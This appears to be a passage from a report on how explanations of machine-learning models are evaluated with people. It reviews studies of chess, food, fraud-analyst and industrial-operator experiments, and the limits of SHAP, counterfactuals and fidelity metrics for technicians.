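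*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) showed this with chess puzzles. Online workers practised two tactics, and an AI agent recommended the right move whenever they chose a wrong one. One group received only the recommendation. A second group also read a placebo explanation that added nothing to it, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third read an informative one instead, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". Everyone then solved up to five puzzles without help. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves, so the experiment tests ways of evaluating explanations rather than a particular explainer.

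The test score rewarded speed and few moves. It averaged 0.129 with informative explanations, 0.102 with placebo explanations and 0.110 with none. Only the difference between the informative and placebo groups was statistically significant. The three groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction or in their ratings of how much the agent's explanations helped. The placebo group had done best during practice, with an average of 0.130, but its score fell by about a fifth once the help stopped.

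Shymanski and colleagues expected any explanation to raise satisfaction and still claim in their abstract that it did, but their data do not support this. The study is also weakened because the researchers discarded 163 of 371 test attempts as unfinished, too slow or too full of mistakes. About 30 survey responses per group may also have been too few to detect a moderate difference in satisfaction.

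A follow-up, *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), gives stronger evidence. In the study, 189 people were asked to choose the best age for claiming a US state pension in a series of invented cases. A placebo explanation stated that filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run. The informative version gave the reason, which was that this person will live long, so higher monthly payments make a later start worthwhile. In a test without help, people who had read informative explanations missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 years in the placebo group and 2.87 years in the group without explanations. Yet an equivalence test showed that the informative and placebo groups were equally satisfied with the agent, to within half a point on the seven-point scale. This is better evidence of equal satisfaction than failing to find a difference.

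The group given informative explanations had significantly lower error than the placebo group, but not significantly lower error than the group given no explanations. A placebo comparison shows whether an explanation's content matters, but it cannot replace a comparison with the output alone.

People who made smaller errors in the test rated the practice session more highly and the explanations as more helpful, whichever kind of explanation they had read. The correlations with error were −0.39 and −0.32. These ratings therefore partly measured how well people had done. In a factory survey, a heatmap could get better ratings simply because the inspectors who used it had easier boards to check.

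### Predicting the model's output

In a more demanding test, called forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. Someone who predicts well has learned something about the model. But an inspector can already see the quality score and has to judge the board, so prediction is only a proxy for the real task.

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, checked whether results from this proxy carry over to decisions. They showed people 24 photographs of plates of food. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients, and was right 75% of the time. Its explanations were either four similar plates or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

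In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In another, 65 people saw the AI's recommendation and an explanation and then decided for themselves. For comparison, 19 people saw only the recommendation and 18 worked without the AI.

| | People predict the AI's answer | People make the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted this explanation type more | Similar plates (58%) | Ingredient lists (65%) |
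| Preferred this explanation type | Similar plates (62%) | Ingredient lists (63%) |
| Correct answers overall | 64% with either type | No significant difference |
| Correct answers when the AI was wrong | No significant difference | 63% with similar plates, 48% with ingredient lists |

People's preferences reversed between the two tasks. When they made the decisions themselves, they trusted the ingredient lists more than the similar plates, but they accepted more of the AI's wrong recommendations when shown the lists. Nothing in the prediction task's results indicated that similar plates would help people catch the AI's mistakes.

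Buçinca and colleagues attribute the reversal to mental effort. People have to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, but when making a decision they can skip it and follow the recommendation. A small think-aloud study fits this account. Eight of its eleven participants preferred the similar plates, as people had in the prediction task, perhaps because talking while deciding made them examine the explanations. Technicians who comment on their work for an observer may also read an explanation more carefully than they would on a normal shift.

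The participants were lay people judging food, and the comparison groups were small, though the researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, raise the related objection that forward simulation does not test whether people know when a model is likely to be wrong, which anyone relying on it needs to know. They suggest asking people directly whether a particular output is uncertain.

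### Decision accuracy and correct reliance

Decision accuracy is the share of cases that people get right in their own task. In a 2018 trial, five anaesthetists judged the risk of low blood oxygen from recorded surgeries, and they did better with a model's predictions and SHAP explanations than without them. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, criticise the trial for not including a comparison with the model's predictions alone. Without that comparison, the trial could not show whether the explanations contributed anything.

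In the food experiment, people were right 46% of the time without AI, 68% with a simulated AI's recommendation and 74% with a recommendation and an explanation. The explanations helped, but the AI alone would have been right 75% of the time.

An average can also hide how people rely on a model. Correct reliance means accepting the output when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong, so researchers have to report these cases separately. When the AI was right, people answered correctly 78% of the time with similar plates and 81% with ingredient lists, a difference that may be due to chance. When it was wrong, they answered correctly 63% of the time with similar plates and 48% with ingredient lists. If the AI is right in three cases out of four, these rates average out to about 74% and 73%, which makes the two explanations look almost equal.

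The better choice may also depend on how often the model is wrong. If the AI were right 95% of the time and people behaved the same way, ingredient lists would lead to slightly higher accuracy (79% against 77%), but people would still miss more of the AI's mistakes. Whether that matters depends on how serious a missed error is, which neither accuracy nor reliance rates measure.

### Three fraud analysts and seven versions of the same screen

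Few experiments have measured operational cost and time with professionals doing their normal work. Amarasinghe and colleagues did so with fraud analysts at a large online retailer. The analysts' task resembles industrial inspection because a model scores each case, a person makes the final decision in about a minute, and one kind of error costs more than the other.

The retailer's model, a random forest, gives each order a fraud score from 0 to 1,000. The system automatically approves most orders below 500 and rejects those above 617. Analysts review the uncertain cases in between, along with some that special rules flag. They can approve an order, decline it or escalate it to a senior colleague.

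Three professional analysts, all that were available for this work, reviewed past orders in seven versions of the screen, known as the arms of the experiment. Each arm contained 500 orders, of which about 15% were fraudulent, as in normal operation. The arms were:

- the order data alone;
- the data and the fraud score;
- the data, the score and an explanation from TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for models built from decision trees;
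- the same with an explanation from TreeInterpreter, another explainer for such models;
- the same with an explanation from LIME;
- the same with a placebo explanation made of randomly chosen features;
- the same with a placebo explanation made of irrelevant features, such as the seconds in the order's timestamp.

Each explanation from TreeSHAP, TreeInterpreter or LIME listed the six features with the largest contributions, with those that pointed towards fraud in red and those that pointed away from it in green.

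The researchers measured the cost of errors as "percent dollar regret", the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a share of the revenue that perfect decisions would have brought:

Regret = [Σ (β + δλ)v over blocked legitimate orders + Σ αv over approved fraudulent orders] / Σ (1 + λ)v over all legitimate orders

Here v is the value of an order, and the customer's future business is worth λ = 3 times v. A blocked customer abandons the purchase with probability β = 0.5 and leaves the retailer for good with probability δ = 0.1. Approving a fraudulent order costs α = 3 times v. (The paper prints α as −3 but treats it as a cost.) The researchers based these parameters on sales data and conversations with the analysts. When they tried other plausible values, regret still did not differ significantly between the arms.

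For a $100 order, blocking a legitimate customer costs $80 and approving a fraud costs $300. Suppose an analyst approves 100 such orders without looking, and 15 are fraudulent. The analyst is right 85% of the time, but loses $4,500 out of a possible $34,000, a regret of 13.2%. In every arm of the experiment, accuracy was below 85% and regret was below 13.2%. Judged by accuracy alone, the professionals in the experiment would look worse than this analyst, even though their regret was lower.

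The analysis counted escalated orders as correct decisions but added 600 seconds for the senior colleague's work. These were the results:

| Arm | Regret (%) | Mean time (seconds) | Accuracy (%) | Fraud caught (%) | Escalated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data alone | 9.5 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 48.6 | 5.9 |
| Score | 8.9 | 51.3 | 82.2 | 49.3 | 2.2 |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 9.7 | 67.3 | 81.9 | 38.4 | 3.2 |
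| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0 | 65.6 | 80.9 | 40.5 | 2.8 |
| Score and LIME | 11.6 | 57.7 | 83.2 | 38.7 | 2.6 |
| Score and random features | 9.0 | 56.3 | 82.7 | 38.7 | 1.2 |
| Score and irrelevant features | 9.7 | 62.2 | 81.2 | 29.9 | 1.6 |

The score made the analysts faster and more accurate but did not significantly reduce regret. They caught about as much fraud as before. Accuracy improved mostly because they blocked fewer legitimate customers, and those mistakes cost less than missed fraud.

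Explanations did not significantly improve regret, accuracy or escalations compared with the score alone. The mean time per order rose from 51.3 seconds to 67.3 with TreeSHAP and 65.6 with TreeInterpreter, and both increases were significant. About 6 of the 16 seconds added with TreeSHAP came from escalations, because analysts escalated one percentage point more orders and each escalation counted as 600 seconds. The analysts presumably spent most of the rest reading and checking the explanations.

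Meanwhile, the analysts reported more confidence. In an earlier, longer version of the paper, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) found that analysts chose the highest confidence rating, "I'm sure", for 24% of decisions with the score alone, 27% with TreeSHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. The increases for TreeInterpreter and LIME were significant. LIME had the highest confidence and also the highest regret, although the difference in regret could be due to chance.

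The results from the placebo arms are evidence against the idea that people will accept any explanation. When the explanations showed random or irrelevant features, the analysts' confidence fell back to about its level with the score alone. They also rated the available information lower than in the arms without explanations, although the data and score were the same. Their ratings clearly depended on the content of the explanations, but their decisions were not measurably worse with placebos, so ratings can separate sensible explanations from nonsense without showing which ones are useful.

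### Why an earlier study pointed the other way

The experiment revised an earlier one with the same retailer, three analysts and explainers, reported in *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021). In the earlier experiment, the analysts were most accurate, at 62%, when they saw only the data. Their accuracy fell to 51% when they also saw the score, and rose to between 57% and 60% when explanations were added. The results suggested that the score made the analysts' decisions worse and that explanations partly offset this.

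Amarasinghe and colleagues changed several features of that design:

- **Share of fraud.** The 2021 sample was half fraudulent. The later one kept the real rate of 15%.
- **Measure of success.** Dollar regret replaced accuracy as the main measure.
- **Choices.** Analysts could now escalate an order, as they can at work.
- **Sample size.** Each arm had 500 orders, instead of 200 in the arms without explanations and 300 in those with them.
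- **Comparisons.** The later study added the two placebo arms and asked the same questions about confidence in every arm.

The share of fraud matters because the analysts approved most orders. Jesus and colleagues reported how often the analysts caught fraud and how often they blocked legitimate orders, so one can recalculate accuracy for a sample with 15% fraud. If the analysts had behaved the same way, they would have been right about 77% of the time with the data alone, 72% with the score and 78% to 80% with explanations, and the data alone would no longer have given the highest accuracy. Analysts used to seeing little fraud may also have approved too many orders in a sample where half were fraudulent.

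Measuring regret instead of accuracy affects the conclusion about the score more than the conclusion about explanations. In the later study, the score improved accuracy but not regret, and explanations improved neither. Explanations had looked helpful in 2021 because accuracy with the score alone was so low, and that figure came from only 200 orders. In the later study, accuracy with the score alone was 82%, so there was no loss for explanations to make up. The researchers changed several things at once, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed.

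The two studies also disagree less about explanations than the later paper suggests. Jesus and colleagues reported in 2021 that the improvement in accuracy over the score alone was not significant, but Amarasinghe and colleagues say that study attributed a significant rise in accuracy to the explainers. So neither study established that explanations improved the analysts' decisions.

### How far the fraud result reaches

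Three analysts cannot represent all fraud analysts, let alone maintenance technicians. The researchers randomly assigned orders to the experiment's arms and used statistical models to account for differences between the analysts. The slowdown remained, but the experiment cannot show whether, for example, beginners would benefit more from explanations.

The analysts also saw the arms in a fixed order, starting with the data alone, then the score, then TreeSHAP, and finally the placebos. Some of the speed they gained with the score may therefore come from practice. Practice does not explain why they slowed down when they saw explanations, but unfamiliarity might, at least for TreeSHAP. By the time they saw the placebos, they may have learned to ignore explanations, which weakens any comparison between the placebos and TreeSHAP.

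The lack of a significant difference is also weak evidence that the explainers had no effect. With 15% fraud, an arm of 500 orders contains only about 75 fraudulent ones. The share of fraud caught was roughly ten percentage points lower with each explainer than with the score alone. A real drop of that size would be expensive, but the experiment was too small to distinguish it from chance. It could also have missed a modest benefit.

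Interviews with the analysts suggest further limits. Amarasinghe and colleagues report that one analyst stopped using explanations that made no sense and became faster, while another read and double-checked them. Some of this checking might not happen in live work. Unlike at work, the analysts received no feedback on their decisions during the experiment, so they had little chance to learn when an explanation deserved attention. They asked to see how accurate similar explanations had been in the past and to have the important details in one window.

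### Do fidelity scores predict human performance?

If fidelity scores predicted how useful explanations are to people, developers could choose an explainer by computing its score and skip most experiments with people. The fraud study offers a rough test because it compared TreeSHAP, which derives its values from the model, with randomly chosen features, which have no systematic connection to the model's calculation. Regret was 9.7% with TreeSHAP and 9.0% with random features, and the difference was not significant. However, the researchers did not compute fidelity scores, and the analysts may have ignored both kinds of explanation.

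Research on images gives mixed results. *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder* (Müller, Thoß and colleagues, 2024) reviews several earlier experiments, including two on heatmaps. According to this review, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) found that people classified images no better with heatmaps than without them, whether the heatmaps marked highly relevant or completely irrelevant areas. The review also reports that Colin and colleagues (2022) found that the benefit depended on the task. Heatmaps helped people detect a model's biases and infer its visual strategies, but not understand its failures. A heatmap could therefore help an engineer check a model without helping the inspector who uses that model.

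The review also describes a 2021 comparison of four explainers in which people saw only the parts of an image that an explainer had marked. They recognised images better from connected areas than from scattered pixels. The explainers' ranking in this test did not match their scores on computed fidelity metrics.

Müller and colleagues then tested people and a model on the same image fragments. They took 60 photographs of objects, indoor scenes and landscapes and hid all but the most important 5% of each. They chose that 5% in four ways: from people's eye movements, from areas people outlined by hand, with Grad-CAM, and with XRAI, an explainer that scores whole regions of an image. Participants saw a label such as "desert", then a fragment, and pressed a key to say whether the two matched. The neural network whose decisions Grad-CAM and XRAI explained also classified the fragments, which is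 a rough test of fidelity, much like one step of the insertion test.

In the first experiment, the 24 participants took 1,210 milliseconds to respond to XRAI's fragments of indoor scenes and 938 milliseconds to respond to Grad-CAM's. Response times for objects did not differ significantly between the two explainers. Across the experiments, Grad-CAM's fragments were easy to interpret for indoor scenes and landscapes but not for objects, while the reverse was true of XRAI's.

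People and the network classified fragments from largely the same explainers well, but their performance diverged on fragments chosen by humans. Higher fidelity can therefore accompany better human performance, at least when an explainer chooses the fragments and people see nothing else. This may not hold in factories, where an inspector usually sees the whole board and has to decide whether to believe the model.

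In *Impact of Fidelity and Robustness of Machine Learning Explanations on User Trust*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues varied fidelity directly. Thirty people predicted students' grades. In two conditions, they saw LIME or SHAP explanations that the researchers had either adjusted by hand to match the model's most important features or altered to deviate from them. In a third, they saw no explanation.

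Self-reported trust did not differ significantly among the three conditions. The study's "behaviour-based trust" measure is the share of appropriate decisions, so it is closer to a measure of task performance. People did better with either kind of explanation than with none, but high and low fidelity did not differ significantly. The study was small, and participants could use the true importance of the features when they made their predictions, so they could have corrected for a poor explanation. The result is therefore weak evidence that fidelity doesn't matter.

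Wang and colleagues also varied robustness, meaning how similar the explanation stays when the input changes slightly. Participants made more appropriate decisions when explanations were stable, but their self-reported trust did not change. If the researchers had used only the questionnaire, they would have missed the difference.

*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) compares seven computed metrics for counterfactual explanations with people's ratings of the explanations' quality, rather than with people's performance. Only one metric, a "trust score", correlated significantly with the overall rating, at r = 0.307, which accounts for about 9% of the variation. The other six correlations were below 0.1 in absolute value, and the pattern varied between datasets. These metrics are poor substitutes for asking users, and users' ratings are themselves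 a weak measure of usefulness.

Trust does not reliably rise with fidelity either. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study of text explanations in which low fidelity reduced trust. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) found the opposite effect when they explained a biased model in two ways. According to Buçinca and colleagues, participants trusted the model almost ten times more with misleading explanations than with truthful ones that revealed its bias. The truthful explanations reduced trust for a good reason, but a company choosing by trust ratings would have picked the misleading ones.

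## Why a faithful explanation may not help the person who receives it

The fraud analysts spent longer on each order when they saw TreeSHAP explanations, but their decisions did not measurably improve. Studies in industrial plants and on trains suggest several reasons why a highly faithful explanation can fail to help its user. It may use quantities the user does not recognise, or include more detail than the user has time to read. It may explain a score to someone who needs to know what to do next, or reach someone who has no power to act. Even a perfect explanation of the model may not show what is wrong with the machine.

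### Features that technicians do not recognise

García-Méndez and colleagues built their fault predictor for the Porto metro from the sixteen signals of the air production unit. For each signal, they calculated six statistics, from an average to a Fourier transform, over four time windows of different lengths. This added 24 features per signal, for a total of 400 including the original sixteen.

In one example, the system predicts an air leak in the air dryer, and the first of the five most representative features it lists is "FFT of Reservoirs from Q1-size sliding window". "Reservoirs" is the pressure in the compressed-air tanks, and FFT stands for fast Fourier transform. Q1 is the first quartile of the gaps between low points in the signals, which gives a window of the last 116 readings, or about two minutes. A technician who decodes all this learns that the oscillation of the tank pressure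 mattered, but not which frequency was unusual.

The list is also an incomplete record of the calculation. The system compiles it by following the case down the decision trees and counting a feature only at tests where its value exceeds the threshold. A pressure that has fallen too low could therefore drive the prediction without appearing in the list, and clearer feature names would not fix that.

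The obscure features do seem to improve the predictions. With only averages and standard deviations, the best model reached an accuracy of 97.5%, but its F1 score for one of the two types of air leak was just 0.61. With the full set of statistics, accuracy rose to 99.6% and that F1 score to 0.98. But the data contain only three failures, and the model trains on each reading right after predicting it. By the middle of a failure, it has trained on the beginning of the same one, so the gain may be smaller for a leak it hasn't trained on.

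A designer can keep such features and translate them back into sensors for the technician. The second half of the Porto message does roughly this. For example, it lists the "DV pressure" sensor as having shown a significant change for more than 30 minutes. This sensor measures the compressor pressure while the drying towers discharge water, so a technician can connect it with the dryer. The same four sensors appear in the message's list of abnormal sensors and in the reasons for the model's output, though two such lists need not match. García-Méndez and colleagues intended the feature names for machine-learning experts and gave maintenance staff a dashboard with current values and plots of normal and abnormal behaviour.

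### Detail and precision cost attention

Darm and colleagues consulted three experts about the ore-crushing explanations: two process engineers and a specialist in ore-crushing machines. The experts skipped the breakdown of contributions and looked for the recommendation. They preferred a percentage of the maximum speed to raw units, and "165 bar" to "166.8 bar". In response, the researchers removed the raw SHAP values and started each explanation with a one-sentence summary.

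The reviewers skipped the breakdown because it was more detailed than they needed. Twenty of the inputs describe the ore's particle sizes, one for each sieve size. On average, each of them moved the recommended pressure by about a tenth of a bar or less. People who prefer 165 to 166.8 have no use for tenths of a bar, however accurate they are. SHAP values can be added together, so the system can merge the twenty numbers into one entry, such as "coarser ore: +0.5 bar", without changing the total. The merged entry hides which particle sizes mattered, but only an engineer investigating the ore supply is likely to need that detail.

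Rounding needs more care because it can change the recommendation. Rounding 166.8 to 165 removes 1.8 bar, more than half the size of the 3 bar change recommended in the published scenario, from 125 to 122. Rounding those two settings to the nearest five gives 125 and 120, which increases the change to 5 bar. The right precision depends on the smallest difference that matters to the decision.

This is weak evidence about operators, because the paper's conclusion mentions feedback from plant operators but none of the three reviewers it describes is one. Operators usually have less time than engineers and may want even less detail. The formal user study that Darm and colleagues plan could test this.

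### A reason for the score instead of a next step

A feature attribution explains why a score is high, but an operator is more likely to ask what to do or why this is happening now.

The usual baseline, the average, makes it hard to answer "Why now?" Suppose an alarm sounds when the sum of a temperature reading and a vibration reading, both measured from their averages, exceeds 3.5. The temperature has been at 3 for months. This morning the vibration rose from 0 to 1, and the alarm sounded. Measured from the average, temperature contributes 3 to the sum and vibration 1, so temperature ranks first. Measured from yesterday's readings, temperature contributes 0 and vibration 1. Both attributions are correct, but only the second shows the operator what changed. The ore-crushing explanation avoids this problem because it compares the new setting with the previous one.

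Answering "What should I do?" takes more than a different baseline. Pulp mill operators cook wood chips to remove lignin, the substance that binds the fibres, and the Kappa number measures how much lignin is left. For *Designing Explainable and Counterfactual-Based AI Interfaces for Operators in Process Industries*, Zhang, Methnani and colleagues first observed and interviewed ten operators at two Swedish mills. When Kappa drifted, the operators wanted to know whether it would leave the desired range and which adjustment would bring it back. They looked for deviations in the past eight hours. If that wasn't enough, they searched the plant's records for a similar situation, sometimes from a year earlier, to see what had worked.

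The researchers built a prototype around this habit. It explained a forecast in two ways, by showing the importance of each sensor and by showing five similar past situations in which Kappa had stayed between 27 and 32. The past situations served as counterfactuals because they showed conditions with the outcome the operators wanted. Five operators tried the prototype. Three chose the counterfactuals when asked which explanation helped them find out what to adjust, and one chose both kinds. Four chose both when asked which helped them understand the forecast.

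The operators' answers are preferences, and the researchers told them to treat the prototype as a mock-up because some sensors had the wrong names. The answers still suggest that an explanation can help someone understand a forecast without helping them choose an adjustment.

*eXplainable AI Interfaces With (and for) Expert Operators* (Hashmati, Wärnberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar wish for practical help. One pulp operator wanted the system to respond by suggesting an action. In design workshops, six operators favoured a forecast graph where they could add a planned adjustment and see the forecast change. Three others later tried a mock-up of the graph, and one said that today "we guess a lot".

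Feature attributions can also be actionable when the next step is to inspect the equipment. Dix, Koltermann and colleagues, in *XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*, showed a dashboard to five operators of a coal-fired power plant in Boxberg, Germany. An autoencoder detected anomalies, and a ring-shaped chart showed how much each signal contributed to its reconstruction error. The operators rated this chart highest of the dashboard's explanations because it would help the control room decide where to send a field operator. The ratings come from interviews of about fifteen minutes and do not show that anyone found faults faster, but they are evidence against the view that attributions are useful only to data scientists. The name of a sensor helps an operator who can send a colleague to check it, but is of little help to one who must choose a chemical dose.

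### Missing context and missing authority

An explanation can cover everything the model used and still omit what the user needs to judge it. The pulp operators who tried the historical comparisons asked when each situation had occurred, whether a value came from a sensor or the laboratory, and what outside influences were present. Moisture in the wood chips, for instance, can affect the process without being an input to the model. At the power plant, one field operator said that a person standing next to an engine can hear a strange noise that nobody in the control room would notice.

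Timing is another part of the context. According to Hashmati and colleagues, an adjustment in the pulp process typically takes several hours to show its effect, but their interface forecasts Kappa only 90 minutes ahead. An operator may therefore test an adjustment on the graph and see little change because the forecast ends before most of the effect would appear.

Even a user with all the relevant information may not be allowed to act on it. The survey *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* argues that it is useless to tell operators how uncertain a system is if they lack the authority to override it. For fatigue monitoring, it recommends instructions such as lowering a workbench to reduce overhead reaching. This is an argument rather than an experimental result. An explanation that attributes a fatigue prediction to chest movement contains no information about the bench, so someone has to add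 knowledge of the workstation. The worker also needs an adjustable bench and permission to adjust it.

An explanation may not help a technician who lacks the authority to act on it. A dairy pilot plant in Ireland used to replace a rotary valve every year, whatever its condition. Under such a rule, explaining the valve's vibration does not change the technician's work. Mhapsekar, O'Shea and colleagues (2026) report in *On Utilization of Edge-AI for condition monitoring towards predictive maintenance* that information from their monitoring system supported a decision to keep the valve in service for a few months longer. The information became useful because the plant was willing to depart from its schedule.

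### Fourteen control-room operators and a hidden forecast

Several of these causes appeared together when researchers tested one dashboard design with eight operators from copper mining and six from paper-pulp production. *Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models* (Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure, and *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues, 2024) reports the interviews.

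The miners' version forecast the result of flotation, the step that separates copper minerals from crushed ore. The pulp version forecast Kappa. Both used a temporal fusion transformer, a neural network that calculates a weight for each input as it produces a forecast. The dashboard showed the forecast, the accuracy of past forecasts and a matrix of the sensors' weights. Operators could also open individual sensors' readings, with attention scores that marked the moments the model had weighted most heavily.

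For safety reasons, the sessions took place on a separate system in a separate room. Each operator worked with two facilitators, who revealed one part of the dashboard at a time and asked the operator to describe it aloud. The facilitators then covered a new forecast with paper and asked the operator, who could still see all the explanations, to point to where the forecast would go. This is the forward simulation test from the previous section. Each session ended with interview questions and a short questionnaire.

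Only four operators used the explanations to predict the forecast. Brorsson and colleagues report two out of seven at the pulp mill and two out of six in mining. These totals do not match their own participant numbers, but the share is about 30% either way. The four had also understood the explanations better earlier in the session. The others checked the sensors they watch every day and predicted the process itself rather than the forecast.

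That was a sensible strategy, since operators normally have to judge where a process is heading without seeing the answer. But it weakens the test, because if the model forecasts well, an experienced operator can match its forecasts without understanding the model. Brorsson and colleagues therefore recommend including cases in which the model is wrong.

In interviews, operators who knew less about AI commonly misread the dashboard by taking an important sensor to be a cause of the predicted change. They were therefore puzzled that Kappa was an important input for forecasting Kappa. The latest value of a slow process is a good guide to the next one, but it doesn't help an operator find out why Kappa rose. Operators also did not understand why the mining model used calendar variables such as the day of the month.

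Most participants believed that the model adjusted the important features by itself to improve its results, and a few thought it could change the process directly. This mistake is easy to make in a plant full of automatic controls, and Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues warn that it could make operators passive. Some participants also read the display of past accuracy as the limits within which the process should stay. Even after the facilitators corrected them, participants generally did not use the display to judge the forecast.

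All eight mining operators struggled to find the information they needed for the prediction task because the dashboard left out sensors they normally rely on. This reason emerged only after several follow-up questions. Rewording the explanation could not have made up for the missing sensors.

The weight matrix did help operators in one clear way, by leading them to examine the high-importance sensors first. They used it as an index to the data, much as the power-plant operators expected to use the ring chart. Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues concluded that feature importance alone was not enough.

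The study had no group that saw the forecast without explanations, and it did not measure decisions about the real process. It therefore shows that participants misunderstood the explanations, but not whether this worsened their performance. The study also did not measure the fidelity of the weights, but even a perfectly accurate weight for Kappa would have caused the same confusion. Researchers from the automation company ABB worked on this study and the other pulp-mill and power-plant studies above, so the similar findings are not fully independent.

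### An explanation of the model is not a diagnosis of the machine

The operators who read importance as cause were looking for something that an attribution does not contain. An invented example shows why. A model estimates the risk that an electric motor will fail. It receives the motor current x₁ and the winding temperature x₂, scaled so that the average of each is 0, but it uses only the current:

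f(x₁, x₂) = x₁

In this invented machine, a blocked cooling duct raises both the temperature and the current. The two are equal in all past data, and today both are 1 because dust has blocked the duct.

With neither input known, SHAP uses the model's average output, 0. With the current known, the output is 1, whether or not the temperature is known as well. The two versions of SHAP disagree about the output when only the temperature is known:

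- Interventional SHAP fills in the current without regard to the temperature, using values from the background data. These average 0, so the output is 0.
- Conditional SHAP fills in only currents that occur together with a temperature of 1. That current is always 1, so the output is 1.

Each input's share is its average effect over the two possible orders, current first or temperature first:

| Version | Share of the current | Share of the temperature |
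|---|---|---|
| Interventional | ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 1 | ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0 |
| Conditional | ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.5 | ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.5 |

Researchers call the interventional answer "true to the model" and the conditional answer "true to the data", and disagree about which is better. By this report's definition, the interventional answer has higher fidelity because the model never uses the temperature. An engineer who wants to know whether a broken temperature sensor could cause false alarms needs the interventional answer. But to calculate it, SHAP runs the model on a current of 0 and a temperature of 1, a combination that never occurs. This does no harm here, but the deceptive models in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* exploited this weakness.

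Conditional SHAP uses only combinations of sensor readings that occur, and it shows that the temperature carries the same information about the risk as the current. That could help an engineer who needs a substitute for a failing current sensor. But it gives half the credit to the temperature, which the model ignores. It also requires an estimate of how all the sensors vary together, which is difficult with many sensors and few faults. The engineer should therefore choose between the versions based on what they want to find out.

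Neither version can include the cooling duct in its explanation, because the duct is not an input. More computing time or a better approximation would not change this. The word "interventional" can mislead, since the method changes the numbers that enter the model, not the motor itself. A technician who takes the current for the cause might reduce the motor's load, silence the alarm and leave the duct blocked. To find the blockage, the technician has to know how the motor works or look inside it. If both readings fall after the technician clears the duct, that is evidence about the cause.

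Drawing on their experience with predictive maintenance, Bobek, Nowaczyk and colleagues (2023) write in *Why Industry 5.0 Needs XAI 2.0?* that rules explaining anomalies can direct an expert to a sensor or module that behaves abnormally, but do not identify the root cause. They warn that an imprecise explanation can mislead a maintenance team into leaving the faulty component unrepaired. Their position paper does not measure how often this happens. The risk is probably lower when people use the explanation as a starting point for investigation, as the power-plant operators did, than when they treat it as an instruction about what to repair.

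### Counterfactuals that nobody can carry out

Counterfactuals have the same problem, even though they seem better suited to action. Suppose the motor alarm sounds whenever the risk is above 0.5. The smallest change that stops it is to lower the current from 1 to 0.5 and leave the temperature at 1, a total change of 0.5. But current and temperature always move together in the data, so a realistic change must lower both by 0.5, for a total of 1. A program that searches for the smallest change will therefore choose a combination that never occurs in the data. Its counterfactual is true of the model, because the change would stop the alarm, but the operator cannot make that change.

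The designer can limit the search to settings that the user controls and build in known links between sensors. Alternatively, the designer can show only real past situations, as Zhang, Methnani and colleagues did in the pulp mill, so that every combination of readings displayed has occurred at least once. But their prototype did not identify the smallest set of changes needed, so the operators had to work out which differences mattered. A past situation may also be out of reach today, for example because the wood chips were drier then.

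As a simpler substitute, the power-plant dashboard plotted each signal's actual course next to the course that the autoencoder reconstructed as normal. Most operators rated this comparison "absolutely helpful", partly because their current screens do not show a signal's limits directly. The plot shows them where a signal should be, but they still have to work out how to get it there.

An operator who tests an adjustment on a forecast graph can get bad advice even if the graph faithfully shows the model's forecast. Longer or hotter cooking removes more lignin and so lowers Kappa. Pulp operators measure the combined effect of time and temperature with a number called the H-factor. If they have usually raised the H-factor when Kappa was too high, the records will contain many cases where both are high. A model trained on these records could then forecast that raising the H-factor will raise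 Kappa, although it actually lowers Kappa. A mill that wants such a tool should check its forecasts against planned adjustments on the real process.

### A dairy valve and the rule behind its labels

The dairy study shows that people may learn little about a machine from a highly accurate model with a readable explanation. Mhapsekar and colleagues used a vibration sensor to collect 1,287 records from a rotary valve at the end of its service life and from its replacement. Each record contained vibration measurements in three directions, to which the researchers added the overall magnitude.

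The researchers needed examples of normal and anomalous vibration to train a classifier, but there is no established criterion for a worn rotary valve. They made their own rule and labelled a record anomalous if its overall magnitude was 0.5 or less, reasoning that a running rotor vibrates continuously, so weaker vibration is a departure from normal operation. The threshold was close to the median, and the rule labelled 45% of the records anomalous. The researchers then gave the model the overall magnitude as one of its inputs.

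The model was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate curve for each input so people can see how it reaches a result. It classified all 258 test records correctly. Its curve for overall magnitude pushed the result towards "anomalous" when the magnitude was below about 0.5 and towards "normal" when it was above. The model had learned the labelling rule, and the explanation showed that rule accurately. Mhapsekar and colleagues acknowledge this and add that a small decision tree could have done the same.

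The second most important input was vibration in the z-direction. This direction accounted on average for 54% of the squared magnitude, mainly because of how the researchers had mounted the sensor, and the training method spread credit among correlated inputs. As with conditional SHAP in the motor example, the input received credit for moving together with the one that determined the answer, not for indicating a particular fault.

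A technician who wants to know whether the valve is wearing out cannot tell from these data, because nobody inspected the valves for wear and the study covers a single valve position in one plant. The labelling rule flagged records with weak vibration, whereas a clustering algorithm, which groups similar records without using labels, isolated the 25 records with the strongest vibration.

Mhapsekar and colleagues propose showing the explanation with each alert so that an operator can confirm the alert before intervening. With this model, the operator could confirm only that the vibration was below 0.5. The researchers want to keep the fixed replacement schedule as a safeguard until someone validates the system against inspected wear.

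### What an unwelcome explanation can reveal

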